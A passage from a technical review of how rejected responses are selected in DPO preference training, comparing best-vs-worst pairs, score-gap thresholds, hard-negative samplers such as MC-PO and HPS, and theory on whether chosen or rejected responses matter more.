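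None of the runs used a random draw. The row for the mean comes closest, because a random response scores at the mean on average, and it has better results than the lowest of 200 in three of the four models. But it probably overstates how well random draws would do, because about one random response in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean, where results were poor. Random draws might offset some of this by adding variety, which the experiment didn't measure.

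The best result for Llama 3 8B Instruct, 48.18%, came from pairing the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean. This is about three points better than best-vs-worst of five. However, the developers of SimPO, a DPO variant, had already reached 48.2% on the same model with best-vs-worst of five, a figure Xiao and colleagues list alongside their own. Differences in tuning between research groups can therefore be as large as the gain from choosing a better position.

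Their follow-up with 400 samples also indicates how noisy the scores are. The same pairing scored 50.7% instead of 48.2%, and pairing the highest response with one a standard deviation above the mean scored 42.3% instead of 38.1%. The main pattern held, as using the lowest response as the rejected one again scored six to seven points worse than using one at the mean. The ranking of rejected responses between the mean and two standard deviations below it is much less certain.

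### The lowest of five as a practical rule

Few developers will sample 200 responses to find one that scores two standard deviations below the mean. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest the simpler rule of choosing the highest-scored of all n responses and rejecting the lowest-scored of five random ones. With n = 5, this is the same as best-vs-worst. As n grows, the chosen response's expected score rises while the rejected response's stays the same.

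They call the lowest-scoring of five responses an effective proxy for one two standard deviations below the mean. Under their own assumption of normal scores, the lowest of five is only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average, and it is two or more below for only 11% of prompts. For about 3% of prompts, even the lowest scores above the mean. A developer would need to take the lowest of about 27 responses to average two standard deviations below the mean.

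The rule can still work because results are fairly flat in this range. Its nearest tested equivalent, pairing the highest-scoring response with one a standard deviation below the mean, beat best-vs-worst of five in every model, though only narrowly for Mistral Instruct. In direct tests of the rule, results mostly improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop between 100 and 200 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. With Skywork, a second reward model, results also improved before levelling off.

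These tests don't isolate the effect of the rejected response, since only the chosen response changes with n. A useful control would keep the highest of 200 as the chosen response and draw the rejected one at random. The paper's comparison with earlier work doesn't test the rule cleanly either. The paper reports 49.1% for its own method with 400 samples, identical to the result for a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, so the figure appears to come from that run and not from the lowest of five.

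### Why the very lowest score may teach little

Something seems to be wrong with the lowest-scoring response in particular, because the size of the score gap can't easily explain the sharp change at the bottom of the scale. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving from the lowest response to the one two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate by five points, although it reduced the expected score gap only from 5.5 to 4.75 standard deviations. Among 200 normally distributed scores, that response is roughly the fifth from the bottom. Moving from there to the mean reduced the gap by another two standard deviations but changed the win rate by less than half a point.

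Degenerate outputs are a plausible cause. Language models sometimes produce repetition, stray code or text in the wrong language, and a reward model will usually give these the lowest scores. Suppose one response in 200 is degenerate and such responses always score lowest. With 200 responses per prompt, the lowest-scored one is then degenerate for 63% of prompts, and the fifth-lowest almost never is. With five responses per prompt, the lowest is degenerate for only 2.5% of prompts. Many of the best-vs-worst pairs from 200 responses would therefore train the policy to avoid gibberish, which it rarely produces anyway. Xiao and colleagues do not report what their lowest-scored responses looked like, so this explanation is conjecture for their data.

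In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested gibberish directly, though for code. They trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 24,248 programming prompts, each with a correct solution as the chosen response. When the rejected response was gibberish of matching length, DPO helped little more than further training on the correct solutions did. Rejecting a wrong program written for a different prompt worked better at every model size, even after the program's tokens were shuffled. A rejected response apparently needs to share something with real attempts at the task. It is an open question whether this holds for chat, which has no line as sharp as the one between a program and noise.

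Reward-model error could also explain the drop, but only if the model occasionally makes huge mistakes, such as giving a very low score to a good answer in an odd format. No experiment here checked for such mistakes. The lowest of many scores is often partly due to ordinary random error, but that isn't enough to explain the drop. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, both normally distributed and each contributing half of the variance. A response that scores 2.75 standard deviations below the mean is then, on average, only half that far below in true quality. The same is true of a response that scores two standard deviations below, so the lower-scoring response is still worse on average.

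Xiao and colleagues suggest overfitting as an explanation. Best-vs-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pairs they tracked, but not the best model. In a comparison of sample sizes, the loss also ended lower with 400 responses than with five, while the win rate fell. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because pairs that are easy to tell apart would be expected to give a low loss anyway. They don't report the loss on held-out pairs, which would rise if the model were overfitting.

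They also argue theoretically that the score gap grows with n, so the logistic function of the gap approaches one and the learning signal fades. But the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores. Even if it did, the gaps would be too small for the two prompts whose ArmoRM scores the paper plots. Their standard deviations are about 0.004 and 0.01, so a gap of 5.5 standard deviations is about 0.05 at most, and σ(0.05) is 0.51, far from saturation. A weaker version of the argument may hold, in which the policy quickly learns to separate terrible responses from the chosen ones and the pair's gradient weight then shrinks.

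Rejecting the response closest to three standard deviations below the mean gave 44.1%, and using four gave 43.6%, both about the same as rejecting the lowest response. These tests were inconclusive because the lowest of 200 responses usually lies less than three standard deviations below the mean, so all three rules would pick the same response for most prompts.

### Tests with other scores and losses

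*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) used the same starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 32 responses per prompt and the Skywork reward model. Best-vs-worst pairs with the SimPO loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.6%. AMPO's own loss, which compares the best response with several rejected ones at once, reached 50.8% when the rejected responses were the lowest-scored ones. The difference is weak evidence about selection, because the loss and the number of rejected responses both changed.

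Their next comparison is cleaner. They used an embedding model to group the responses by meaning, then rejected the lowest-scored response in each group. With the same loss, the win rate rose to 52.4%, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 35.3% to 39.4%. Plots of the embeddings showed that the lowest-scored responses tended to be similar to one another. Taking one from each group makes the rejected responses more varied and usually higher-scored, so either difference could explain the gain. The result is still consistent with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that rejecting the lowest-scored response overall isn't the best use of a large sample.

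Small score gaps remain a problem when an LLM judge supplies the scores. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, with gaps of exactly 1, exactly 2, and 3 or more. Because the sets were the same size, the comparison separates the effect of the gap from the effect of the number of pairs, which Khaki and colleagues' threshold runs did not. Pairs with a gap of 1 did worst on all six measures. On SysBench, a test of following system prompts, one measure was 80.9 for a gap of 1, 82.9 for a gap of 2, and 83.2 for the largest gaps. The largest gaps beat a gap of 2 by 1 to 1.5 points on the three steps of Multi-IF, another instruction-following test, but the two were about even on SysBench. The paper attributes the advantage of large gaps to judge errors but does not test this explanation, for example by having people check the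 labels.

Even when the scores are reliable, the quality of the responses matters as well as the gap between them. *AIR* (2025), a study of how preference datasets are built, favours moderate gaps, but also compared pairs with the same distribution of gaps at different levels of quality. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points overall, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore not equivalent to one scored 3 and 1. Because both responses are better in the higher-scoring pairs, the comparison doesn't show which one is responsible for the gain, though Pan and colleagues would attribute it to the chosen one.

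Once a minimum gap is in place, its exact size seems to matter little. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt for a vision-language model and set the minimum gap at 5. Among the pairs that met this minimum and their checklist rules, choosing those with the largest gaps gave an average of 61.01 on their in-house benchmark, choosing at random gave 60.76, and choosing those with the smallest gaps gave 59.96. The average fell further, to 58.36, when they dropped the rules about essential criteria, and to 59.34 when they let the same response appear in any number of pairs. The result is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' table, where scores vary little in the middle, and comes from a newer and larger model.

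*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect with ratings from a language model. The method trains in rounds on the policy's own responses plus one from a stronger teacher. Raising the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.4 points, and increasing the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1. Each value was tested in a single run, so these differences may be noise. By comparison, three rounds of the full method raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3%, with GPT-4o as both teacher and judge.

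Developers still use best-vs-worst, now often with extra conditions. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge rates helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers pair the highest- and lowest-rated responses, but keep the pair only if the highest rating is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. When whole-number ratings tie, as they often do, the developers draw one response from those tied at the top and up to two from those tied at the bottom. The conditions remove near-ties and pairs with a weak chosen response, the two problems with the best experimental support. They don't remove pairs with a degenerate rejected response, which would easily pass both tests and become more common as the number of candidates grows.

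## Do hard negatives beat random draws?

In direct comparisons, rejecting responses that the policy favours usually beat rejecting random ones by a few points. Most of that evidence comes from one paper, whose experiments are stronger than its theory. Hardly anyone has compared random draws with rejected responses that score close to the chosen one, because the studies that recommend such responses use best-vs-worst pairs as the baseline.

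### Where the idea comes from

Older work on search shows why hard negatives can help. Suppose a search engine has to pick the right document out of a million. It gives each document y a score s(y) and turns the scores into probabilities p(y) with a softmax. Maximum-likelihood training raises the log-probability of the right document, y\*, and the gradient of that log-probability is

∇s(y\*) − Σ p(y) ∇s(y).

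The first term raises the score of the right document, and the second lowers the score of every document in proportion to its current probability. Computing the second term exactly requires going through all million documents at every step, so developers estimate it from a small sample.

If the sample is drawn from the model's own distribution, the estimate is right on average. These draws also tend to be hard negatives, since the model gives them a high probability. Uniform draws mostly hit documents whose probability is already close to zero. If ten wrong documents out of a million hold nearly all the misplaced probability, 100 uniform draws have about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them. Reweighting the uniform draws helps, but the weights depend on a sum over all documents, and estimating that sum from a few draws introduces a bias.

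Two older methods deal with such sums. Noise-contrastive estimation, from 2010, trains a model to tell real data from samples of a known noise distribution. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002, starts from a real data point and takes a few random steps towards points that are probable under the current model. Chen and colleagues applied both to preference training.

### DPO as a way to estimate a sum

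Their derivation assumes that the chosen responses are samples from the ideal policy, the exact solution of the reward problem that DPO starts from. Preference training then becomes a matter of fitting a model to those samples by maximum likelihood. The model is

p(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp h(y) / Z(x),

where h is the implicit reward and μ is the distribution that the candidates come from. On the Nectar dataset, μ stands for the mixture of language models that wrote the responses. Leaving out a part that training cannot change, the negative log-likelihood of a chosen response is

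−h(y⁺) + log Z(x).

Its gradient is −∇h(y⁺) plus the average of ∇h(y) over responses drawn from p. This is the same problem as with the search engine, because Z(x) sums over every possible response.

To estimate Z(x), take M candidates from μ, add the chosen response, and average exp h over all of them. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

−h(y⁺) + log [exp h(y⁺) + exp h(y₁) + … + exp h(y_M)].

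This is the usual loss for picking the right item from a list of M + 1. With a single candidate, it simplifies to −log σ(h(y⁺) − h(y₁)), which is the DPO loss. On this account, a rejected response is a sample used to estimate a sum, and it doesn't have to be bad. Any ordinary response from μ will do, so a random draw is the default. The question is whether another way of sampling gives a better estimate.

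### Drawing what the policy favours

Chen and colleagues' method, MC-PO, borrows its sampling step from contrastive divergence. Before each update, it computes the implicit reward of every candidate and draws the rejected response with probability proportional to the exponential of that reward, then trains on the pair as usual. Contrastive divergence can repeat the draw several times to get a better sample, but MC-PO draws only once to save compute.

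In the five-candidate example, the implicit rewards of B, C, D and E are 0.4, 0.9, −0.5 and −3. MC-PO therefore picks C, the mistake the policy is learning, more than half the time and almost never picks E. The first column below gives these probabilities. The other two show each response's share of the total push once the DPO gradient weight is included.

| Rejected response | Chance of an MC-PO draw | Share of the push, random draw | Share of the push, MC-PO |
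| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 32% | 35% | 31% |
| C | 53% | 42% | 62% |
| D | 13% | 21% | 8% |
| E | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |

A loss that included all four candidates at once would push them down in the proportions shown in the first column. Random draws already come fairly close to these proportions, because the DPO weight is larger for rejected responses with a high implicit reward. MC-PO uses the implicit reward twice, once in the draw and once in the weight, and overshoots the proportions by about as much as random draws undershoot them. Its clearer advantage is that it wastes less training, with an average gradient weight per pair of 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random draws.

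This advantage takes time to appear because MC-PO's first draws are random and stay close to random for a while if β is small. The experiments used β = 0.01, so if training has raised one candidate's log-probability by 50 more than another's, MC-PO is only 1.65 times as likely to draw the first candidate as the second.

### Weak points in the derivation

The chosen responses in these experiments do not come from the ideal policy. On Nectar, each is the top-ranked of seven responses written by various models. The ideal policy would sometimes produce second-best and mediocre answers too, at rates that depend on their rewards.

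Even if the assumption held, maximum likelihood would not recover the ideal policy. If μ is the reference model, the ideal policy is proportional to μ · exp(r/β), and its implicit reward is r plus a constant. But a perfect fit makes the implicit reward h equal to r/β plus a constant. The fitted implicit rewards are therefore too large by a factor of 1/β, or 100 when β = 0.01, and the policy ends up much further from the reference model than it should. The original derivation of DPO from Bradley–Terry doesn't have this problem.

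Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the estimated log Z is unbiased if the chosen response comes from the model p instead of the ideal policy. They take this as support for online training, in which the policy generates the chosen responses. However, if the chosen response were a plain sample from p, the two terms of the full gradient would cancel on average and the policy would learn nothing. Online training works because a judge picks the best of several samples, which means the chosen response is not a plain sample from p, as the proof requires it to be.

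None of this rules out MC-PO as a useful heuristic, but the case for it has to rest on experiments.

### MC-PO against random rejection

Chen and colleagues compared MC-PO with standard DPO that uses a random candidate as the rejected response. They trained two SFT models on Nectar, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The Instruct model generated six responses per prompt, and a 70B Llama model picked the best. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

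| Starting model | Benchmark | Random rejection | MC-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 30.86 ± 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B SFT | Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 52.75 ± 2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 35.84 ± 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 66.90 ± 0.74 |
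| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 76.71 ± 0.24 |

MC-PO did better in all six comparisons, but several of the differences could be chance. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead with the Llama SFT model is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation. The largest gaps are with Mistral, where the baseline varied greatly between runs. MC-PO's results also varied less in every row, which may matter as much to a developer as the higher average.

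The win rates are not length-controlled, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. The judge was Mistral Large, which makes the figures hard to compare with those from other papers. In the Nectar runs, the researchers removed the second-ranked response to every prompt before training to reduce noise, so MC-PO could not use the response ranked closest to the chosen one as a negative. The results support rejecting the answers the policy favours from among those that are clearly worse than the chosen one, but they don't establish the broader claim that hard negatives help.

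One variant of MC-PO always rejects the candidate with the highest implicit reward, and another always rejects the one with the lowest. With all five Nectar candidates, rejecting the highest did about as well as MC-PO, while rejecting the lowest did worse and varied more between runs. Part of the reason is probably that training lowers the implicit reward of the rejected response. The highest candidate is therefore soon replaced by another, but the lowest tends to stay lowest, so the policy keeps training on a pair it has already learned.

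The researchers then removed the better-ranked candidates one by one. MC-PO and the highest-reward variant got worse each time, until only one candidate was left and every rule selected it. Each removal reduced both the number of candidates and their quality, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. It suggests that fairly good answers are useful as rejected responses, as long as they are worse than the chosen one.

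### Several rejected responses at once

The multi-candidate loss allows more than one rejected response per prompt. Chen and colleagues tried up to three with the Llama SFT model, picking them at random or with MC-PO.

| Rejected responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.74 | 35.84 | 60.25 | 63.77 |
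| 2 | 33.73 | 36.73 | 61.53 | 64.53 |
| 3 | 34.36 | 37.40 | 61.16 | 66.16 |

The best evidence for MC-PO comes from the runs with two or three rejected responses, where it leads by three to five points and every standard deviation is below 0.7. Adding more rejected responses helped when they were ones the policy favoured, but barely helped when they were drawn at random.

MC-PO has access to all five candidates during training, which might explain its advantage. To check this, the researchers ran ordinary DPO on a larger dataset that paired the chosen response with every candidate. Training took about four times as long, and the model scored 34.18% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.62% on Arena-Hard, no better than with one random candidate. MC-PO scored higher on both benchmarks with only about 30% more training time than DPO. The extra time comes from computing implicit rewards for candidates that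 aren't then used to train the policy.

### The online version

The online version, OnMC-PO, splits training into three equal parts. At the start of each part, the current policy writes new responses, and the judge again picks the best of six. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 66.90% to 72.63% and the Arena-Hard score from 76.71% to 77.71%.

Most of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from the new responses. Online DPO with random rejection scored 72.63%, the same as OnMC-PO to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. On Arena-Hard it scored 73.28%, more than four points behind OnMC-PO. But that baseline looks weak, since ordinary DPO with random rejection reached 75.88% on the same benchmark without any new responses. The paper gives no standard deviations for online DPO, so it is hard to know how much of the lead would remain if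 the experiment were repeated.

Chen and colleagues suggest that MC-PO has less to choose from when one model writes all the candidates, because the responses are too similar. This matters because most newer recipes sample candidates from the policy.

### Drawing by the reward model's score

Hard Preference Sampling (*HPS*; Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tends to pick rejected responses that score close to the chosen one. It draws each with probability proportional to exp(γ · score), where the scores come from a separate reward model. With γ = 1, it would pick B in the five-candidate example 84% of the time, C 11%, D 4% and E 0.1%. These probabilities can be computed before training, whereas MC-PO needs the current policy.

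During training, the researchers raised γ gradually from −5 to 5. With a strongly negative γ, the method nearly always picks the lowest-scored response, and at zero it draws at random. It concentrates on near-ties only towards the end, although the formula seems to favour these pairs, which did badly in the score-gap experiments. The results come from a schedule that runs from easy pairs to hard ones, so they can't show what the hard pairs contribute.

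They trained Llama 3 8B on two safety-related datasets, Anthropic's HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, adding 100 generated responses to each prompt. The two baselines, neither of which uses random draws, were best-vs-worst and a loss that learns the full ranking of the responses.

The main reported gain from Hard Preference Sampling is in the margin on test pairs (the implicit margin without the factor β), which was 2.72 on HH, against 0.35 for best-vs-worst. A reward model not used in training scored the two methods' answers almost the same, at 0.430 and 0.431. The margin measures how far the model separates two given responses, not what it writes, though Zou and colleagues interpret the larger margin as fewer harmful answers. The policy trained with Hard Preference Sampling had also moved further from the reference model (a KL divergence of 11.8 against 8.5), which tends to widen margins. When they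 raised β to 0.25, the margins were −0.15 and −0.21, and at β = 1 Hard Preference Sampling no longer had an advantage.

The number of candidates for rejection, N, could also matter through the loss, whose general form multiplies the rejected response's term by N. If the version used in training keeps this factor, a pair's gradient weight falls to one half only when the implicit margin reaches log N. With 100 candidates, that margin is 4.6, compared with zero without the factor, so training would widen the margins whichever response it rejected.

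Direct judgments of the answers were more favourable to Hard Preference Sampling. On HH, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred its answers in 58.7% of cases and those of best-vs-worst in 13.6%, with ties in the rest. Twenty human raters gave its answers to 30 prompts an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for best-vs-worst. The method may well improve on best-vs-worst, but a random draw might too, so these results don't show that hard negatives beat random draws.

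Zou and colleagues mix up two kinds of hard negative in their theory. They prove that as γ grows, their loss approaches one that widens the gap between the chosen response and its hardest competitor, defined as the response with the highest implicit reward, here C. But their method samples by the reward model's score, which would favour B. The proof works only if the two measures agree, and Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the gaps the two measures produce.

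### Covering different kinds of bad answer

AMPO contrasts the best response with several rejected ones. Besides the version that groups responses by meaning, Gupta and colleagues tested a more elaborate one, Opt-Select, which picks the rejected responses by solving an optimization problem. It represents each response as a point and chooses k points, S, that make the following sum as small as possible:

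Σ exp(r̄ − rᵢ) · (distance from response i to the nearest point in S).

Here rᵢ is the response's score, between 0 and 1, and r̄ is the average score. The aim is to have a rejected response near every bad answer. Because scores differ by at most 1, the worst possible response gets no more than 2.7 times the weight of the best, so the choice depends much more on where the responses lie than on how bad they are.

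Gupta and colleagues prove that this choice maximises expected reward under two assumptions. The first is that if the probability of a response falls to zero, the probability of similar responses must fall too. The second is that this does not apply to the chosen response, however similar it is to a rejected one. The second assumption fails under likelihood displacement, when the chosen response also becomes less likely, so the proof does not cover one of the main dangers of rejecting good answers.

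Opt-Select reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.9% on Arena-Hard. Simple clustering, which lacks Opt-Select's proof, did slightly better on both. Best-vs-worst, which used a different loss, did worse than either. It also lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.93 to 7.51, while all three versions of AMPO raised it.

These results support choosing varied rejected responses more than choosing hard ones. AMPO doesn't select responses for their high probability under the policy, although its loss penalises the more probable and higher-scored of the selected responses most strongly. A random draw of several responses would also provide variety, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one.

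### A theory that favours easy pairs

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) asked which pairs make DPO learn fastest and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from MC-PO. They studied an idealized policy with exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for each response, so training on one response leaves the numbers for the others unchanged. They defined the error for any two responses as the difference between their true and implicit reward gaps.

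Shi and colleagues show that if both responses are drawn uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588ᵀ. They also give a three-response example in which uniform draws shrink the error by at most a constant factor per step. Their sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which the first response has a high implicit reward and the second a low one. Its error is at most 0.611 raised to the power 2ᵀ − 1, so the bound is roughly squared at each step. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform draws and 0.0000002 for their sampler.

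The reason lies in the shape of the logistic function, which flattens out for large gaps. An error in a wide gap therefore produces a weaker gradient than the same error in a narrow one. If z is the difference between two implicit rewards, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the slope of the function, and one divided by that slope is

2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ.

Drawing pairs in proportion to this expression cancels the effect. Uniform pairs account for the 2 in the expression, and pairs with contrasting implicit rewards account for the rest. The second response in a contrasting pair is drawn with probability proportional to exp(−h). Among B to E, this selects E 88% of the time, whereas MC-PO would pick it 1% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that using true rewards instead of implicit ones gives a result close to best-vs-worst.

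The two theories reach different conclusions because they address different goals. Shi and colleagues want every reward gap to be right, including the gap between a good answer and one that the policy would never write. They also label each pair after drawing it, so the second response isn't always the rejected one. Another of their results is closer to the reasoning behind MC-PO. They prove that a policy's shortfall from the ideal is no larger than the average error over pairs with one response from the ideal policy and the other from the current one. So the errors that matter most for the policy's quality involve responses it is likely to write.

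Their practical method therefore samples near the current policy. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples. In the others, the first response comes from a distribution that exaggerates what training has changed, and the second from one halfway between the policy and the reference model. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the method won 80.7% of comparisons with the reference model, against 78.3% when all pairs were ordinary samples. The paper's headline gain of 7.4 points is over a weaker baseline, which samples from the reference model throughout. On a second dataset, the method won 84.4% of comparisons, against 83.5% for ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged the results, so these figures are weak evidence of how people or other judges would rate the answers.

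### Pairs that stay hard

Gao and colleagues provide the main evidence against hard pairs. They call a pair difficult if it has a high loss under models trained with DPO on other pairs. Such a pair usually has a negative implicit margin, meaning that those models give the rejected response a higher implicit reward than the chosen one. MC-PO deliberately trains on more such pairs.

Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test pairs and recorded when each one's implicit margin rose above 0.4 and stayed there. They did this ten times for each of four models with two to nine billion parameters, using different subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs in a similar order every time.

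When models were trained on pairs sorted from easiest to hardest, performance rose and then fell as training reached the difficult pairs. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into every batch prevented the decline. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, in random order, worked about as well as sorted training did before its decline, so leaving out the difficult pairs mattered more than the order.

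Some of the damage may still come from wrong labels, since the fall was smaller on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs. But using a reward model to correct the UltraFeedback labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by less than a point. Length also plays a part. With Mistral, the raw win rate was 2.6 points below the length-controlled one after ordinary DPO, but 1.8 points above it after training on the easy half. Selecting the easy half evidently favours longer answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

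These findings contradict MC-PO less directly than they seem to. Gao and colleagues compare pairs from different prompts, and a pair can have a high loss because its chosen response is odd or poor. MC-PO keeps the chosen response and changes only the rejected one. It also measures difficulty during training, so if the policy can learn that C is worse than A, rejecting C lowers its implicit reward and MC-PO then selects other candidates. Gao and colleagues' difficult pairs are those that models still get wrong after training on similar data.

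MC-PO can go wrong when a candidate belongs in that group, such as a good answer with a wrong label. Training on other prompts may keep raising the candidate's implicit reward, so the method would keep selecting it. In mathematics, a program that checks answers can catch many such errors, but open-ended chat has no equivalent. Online shops have a similar problem, because a customer might have liked a product they never clicked on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, found that rejecting the highest-scored product barely beat rejecting a random one, while rejecting a random product from the top 50 beat both.

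## Does the rejected response matter as much as the chosen one?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most, which is close to saying that the rejected response hardly affects the result. If that were so, developers would not need to worry about whether to draw rejected responses at random or look for hard negatives. Geng and colleagues conclude instead that models learn from the difference between the two responses, and that the chosen one can be worse than what the model already writes.

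Both teams ran their main experiments on the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from how bad the rejected responses were and which benchmarks the teams used.

### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues start by asking which policy would minimize the DPO loss. For a fixed prompt, let w(y) be the probability that response y is the chosen response in a pair and l(y) the probability that it is the rejected one. Assume the two responses in a pair are drawn independently.

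Now take any two responses, a and b. Pairs that prefer a to b occur with probability w(a)·l(b), and pairs that prefer b to a with probability w(b)·l(a). The loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's predicted preference matches the share of them that a wins:

σ(h(a) − h(b)) = w(a)·l(b) / [w(a)·l(b) + w(b)·l(a)],

where h is the implicit reward. Solving for the difference gives

h(a) − h(b) = log [w(a)/l(a)] − log [w(b)/l(b)].

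Setting h(y) to log [w(y)/l(y)] plus a constant satisfies this for every pair of responses at once. Because h(y) = β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [w(y)/l(y)]^(1/β).

DPO therefore favours responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. The result doesn't require the preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula treats the two distributions symmetrically, since doubling w(y) has the same effect as halving l(y). Pan and colleagues' argument that the chosen response matters more depends on where rejected distributions usually differ. Suppose the reference model writes good, fair, poor and awful answers equally often, and β is 0.1. The table shows what the formula gives for three sets of rejected responses.

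| Kind of answer | Share of chosen | Rejected, set A | Rejected, set B | Rejected, set C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Fair | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Poor | 8% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Awful | 2% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Good answers after training** | | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2% |

Sets A and B differ only in their poor and awful answers, which are rarely the chosen response. Swapping one set for the other changes almost nothing, because good answers have by far the highest ratio in both. In set C, good answers are rejected more often and fair ones less often, so the ratio is 2 for good answers and 3 for fair ones. Raising these ratios to the tenth power makes fair answers 58 times as likely as good ones.

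So it matters a great deal how often good answers are rejected, though it may matter little how bad the bad answers are. Real training is much less extreme than these cases.

The independence assumption also limits the result. If a reward model picks the best and worst of the same candidates, the two responses are not independent. If the data also contain no reversals, the loss has no finite minimum. The assumption fits Geng and colleagues' pairs better, because two models answer each prompt separately.

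### Varying one response at a time

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a 27B reward model. They trained on different combinations of these responses, averaging three runs for each combination. The last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Chosen / rejected | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Win rate |
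| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best / worst | −0.9 | −8.5 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | −0.9 | −4.9 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | −0.9 | −4.2 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | −0.9 | −3.2 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | −3.2 | −8.5 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 | −8.5 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | −4.9 | −8.5 | 25.8 |
| No preference training | | | 12.7 |

When the best response was chosen, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by only 2.9 points, even though the rejected response's mean reward-model score changed by 5.3. Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points for a smaller score change of 4.0. Per point of score, the chosen response had about five times the effect. The score gap between the two responses can't explain this, because best/low and low/worst have similar gaps (4.0 and 3.6) but win rates almost nine points apart.

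The imbalance is much weaker on the other benchmarks. On GSM8K, varying either response moved the score by 1.8 points. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, varying the rejected response moved the score by 1.4 points and varying the chosen one moved it by 1.6. The chosen response had a larger effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (3.4 points against 2.3), and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (6.1 against 3.6). The claim that the chosen response dominates therefore depends heavily on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers.

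Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected response gets better or worse. On UltraFeedback, however, the results on AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval all fell slightly at every step from the worst rejected response to the best. This trend did not appear on Open Assistant 2, a much smaller dataset.

In another test, they kept the chosen responses and swapped the rejected ones to change the gap. Widening the mean gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.4 points, from 31.6% to 33.0%. For a set with slightly worse chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 points, from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

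None of these sets consisted mainly of near-ties, which did much worse than random pairs in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The results from these sets show that making a clearly worse response even worse brings little benefit, but not that a rejected response can safely be almost as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues also cite Khaki and colleagues' comparison of best-vs-worst and best-vs-random as a tie, but its error bars were too wide to show that the two perform equally well.

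### When DPO comes close to plain fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues' strongest theoretical argument concerns a particular kind of online training, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected response each time. At the start, every pair has a gradient weight of one half. The average push from the rejected responses is then proportional to

Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

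The sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero because their probabilities always add up to one. Pushing down each response exactly as often as the policy writes it has no net effect, so only the push towards the chosen responses remains. For small β, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

(β/2) · ∇[SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π‖π₀)],

where the KL term penalises distance from the reference model. DPO has become supervised fine-tuning with a weak tie to its starting point.

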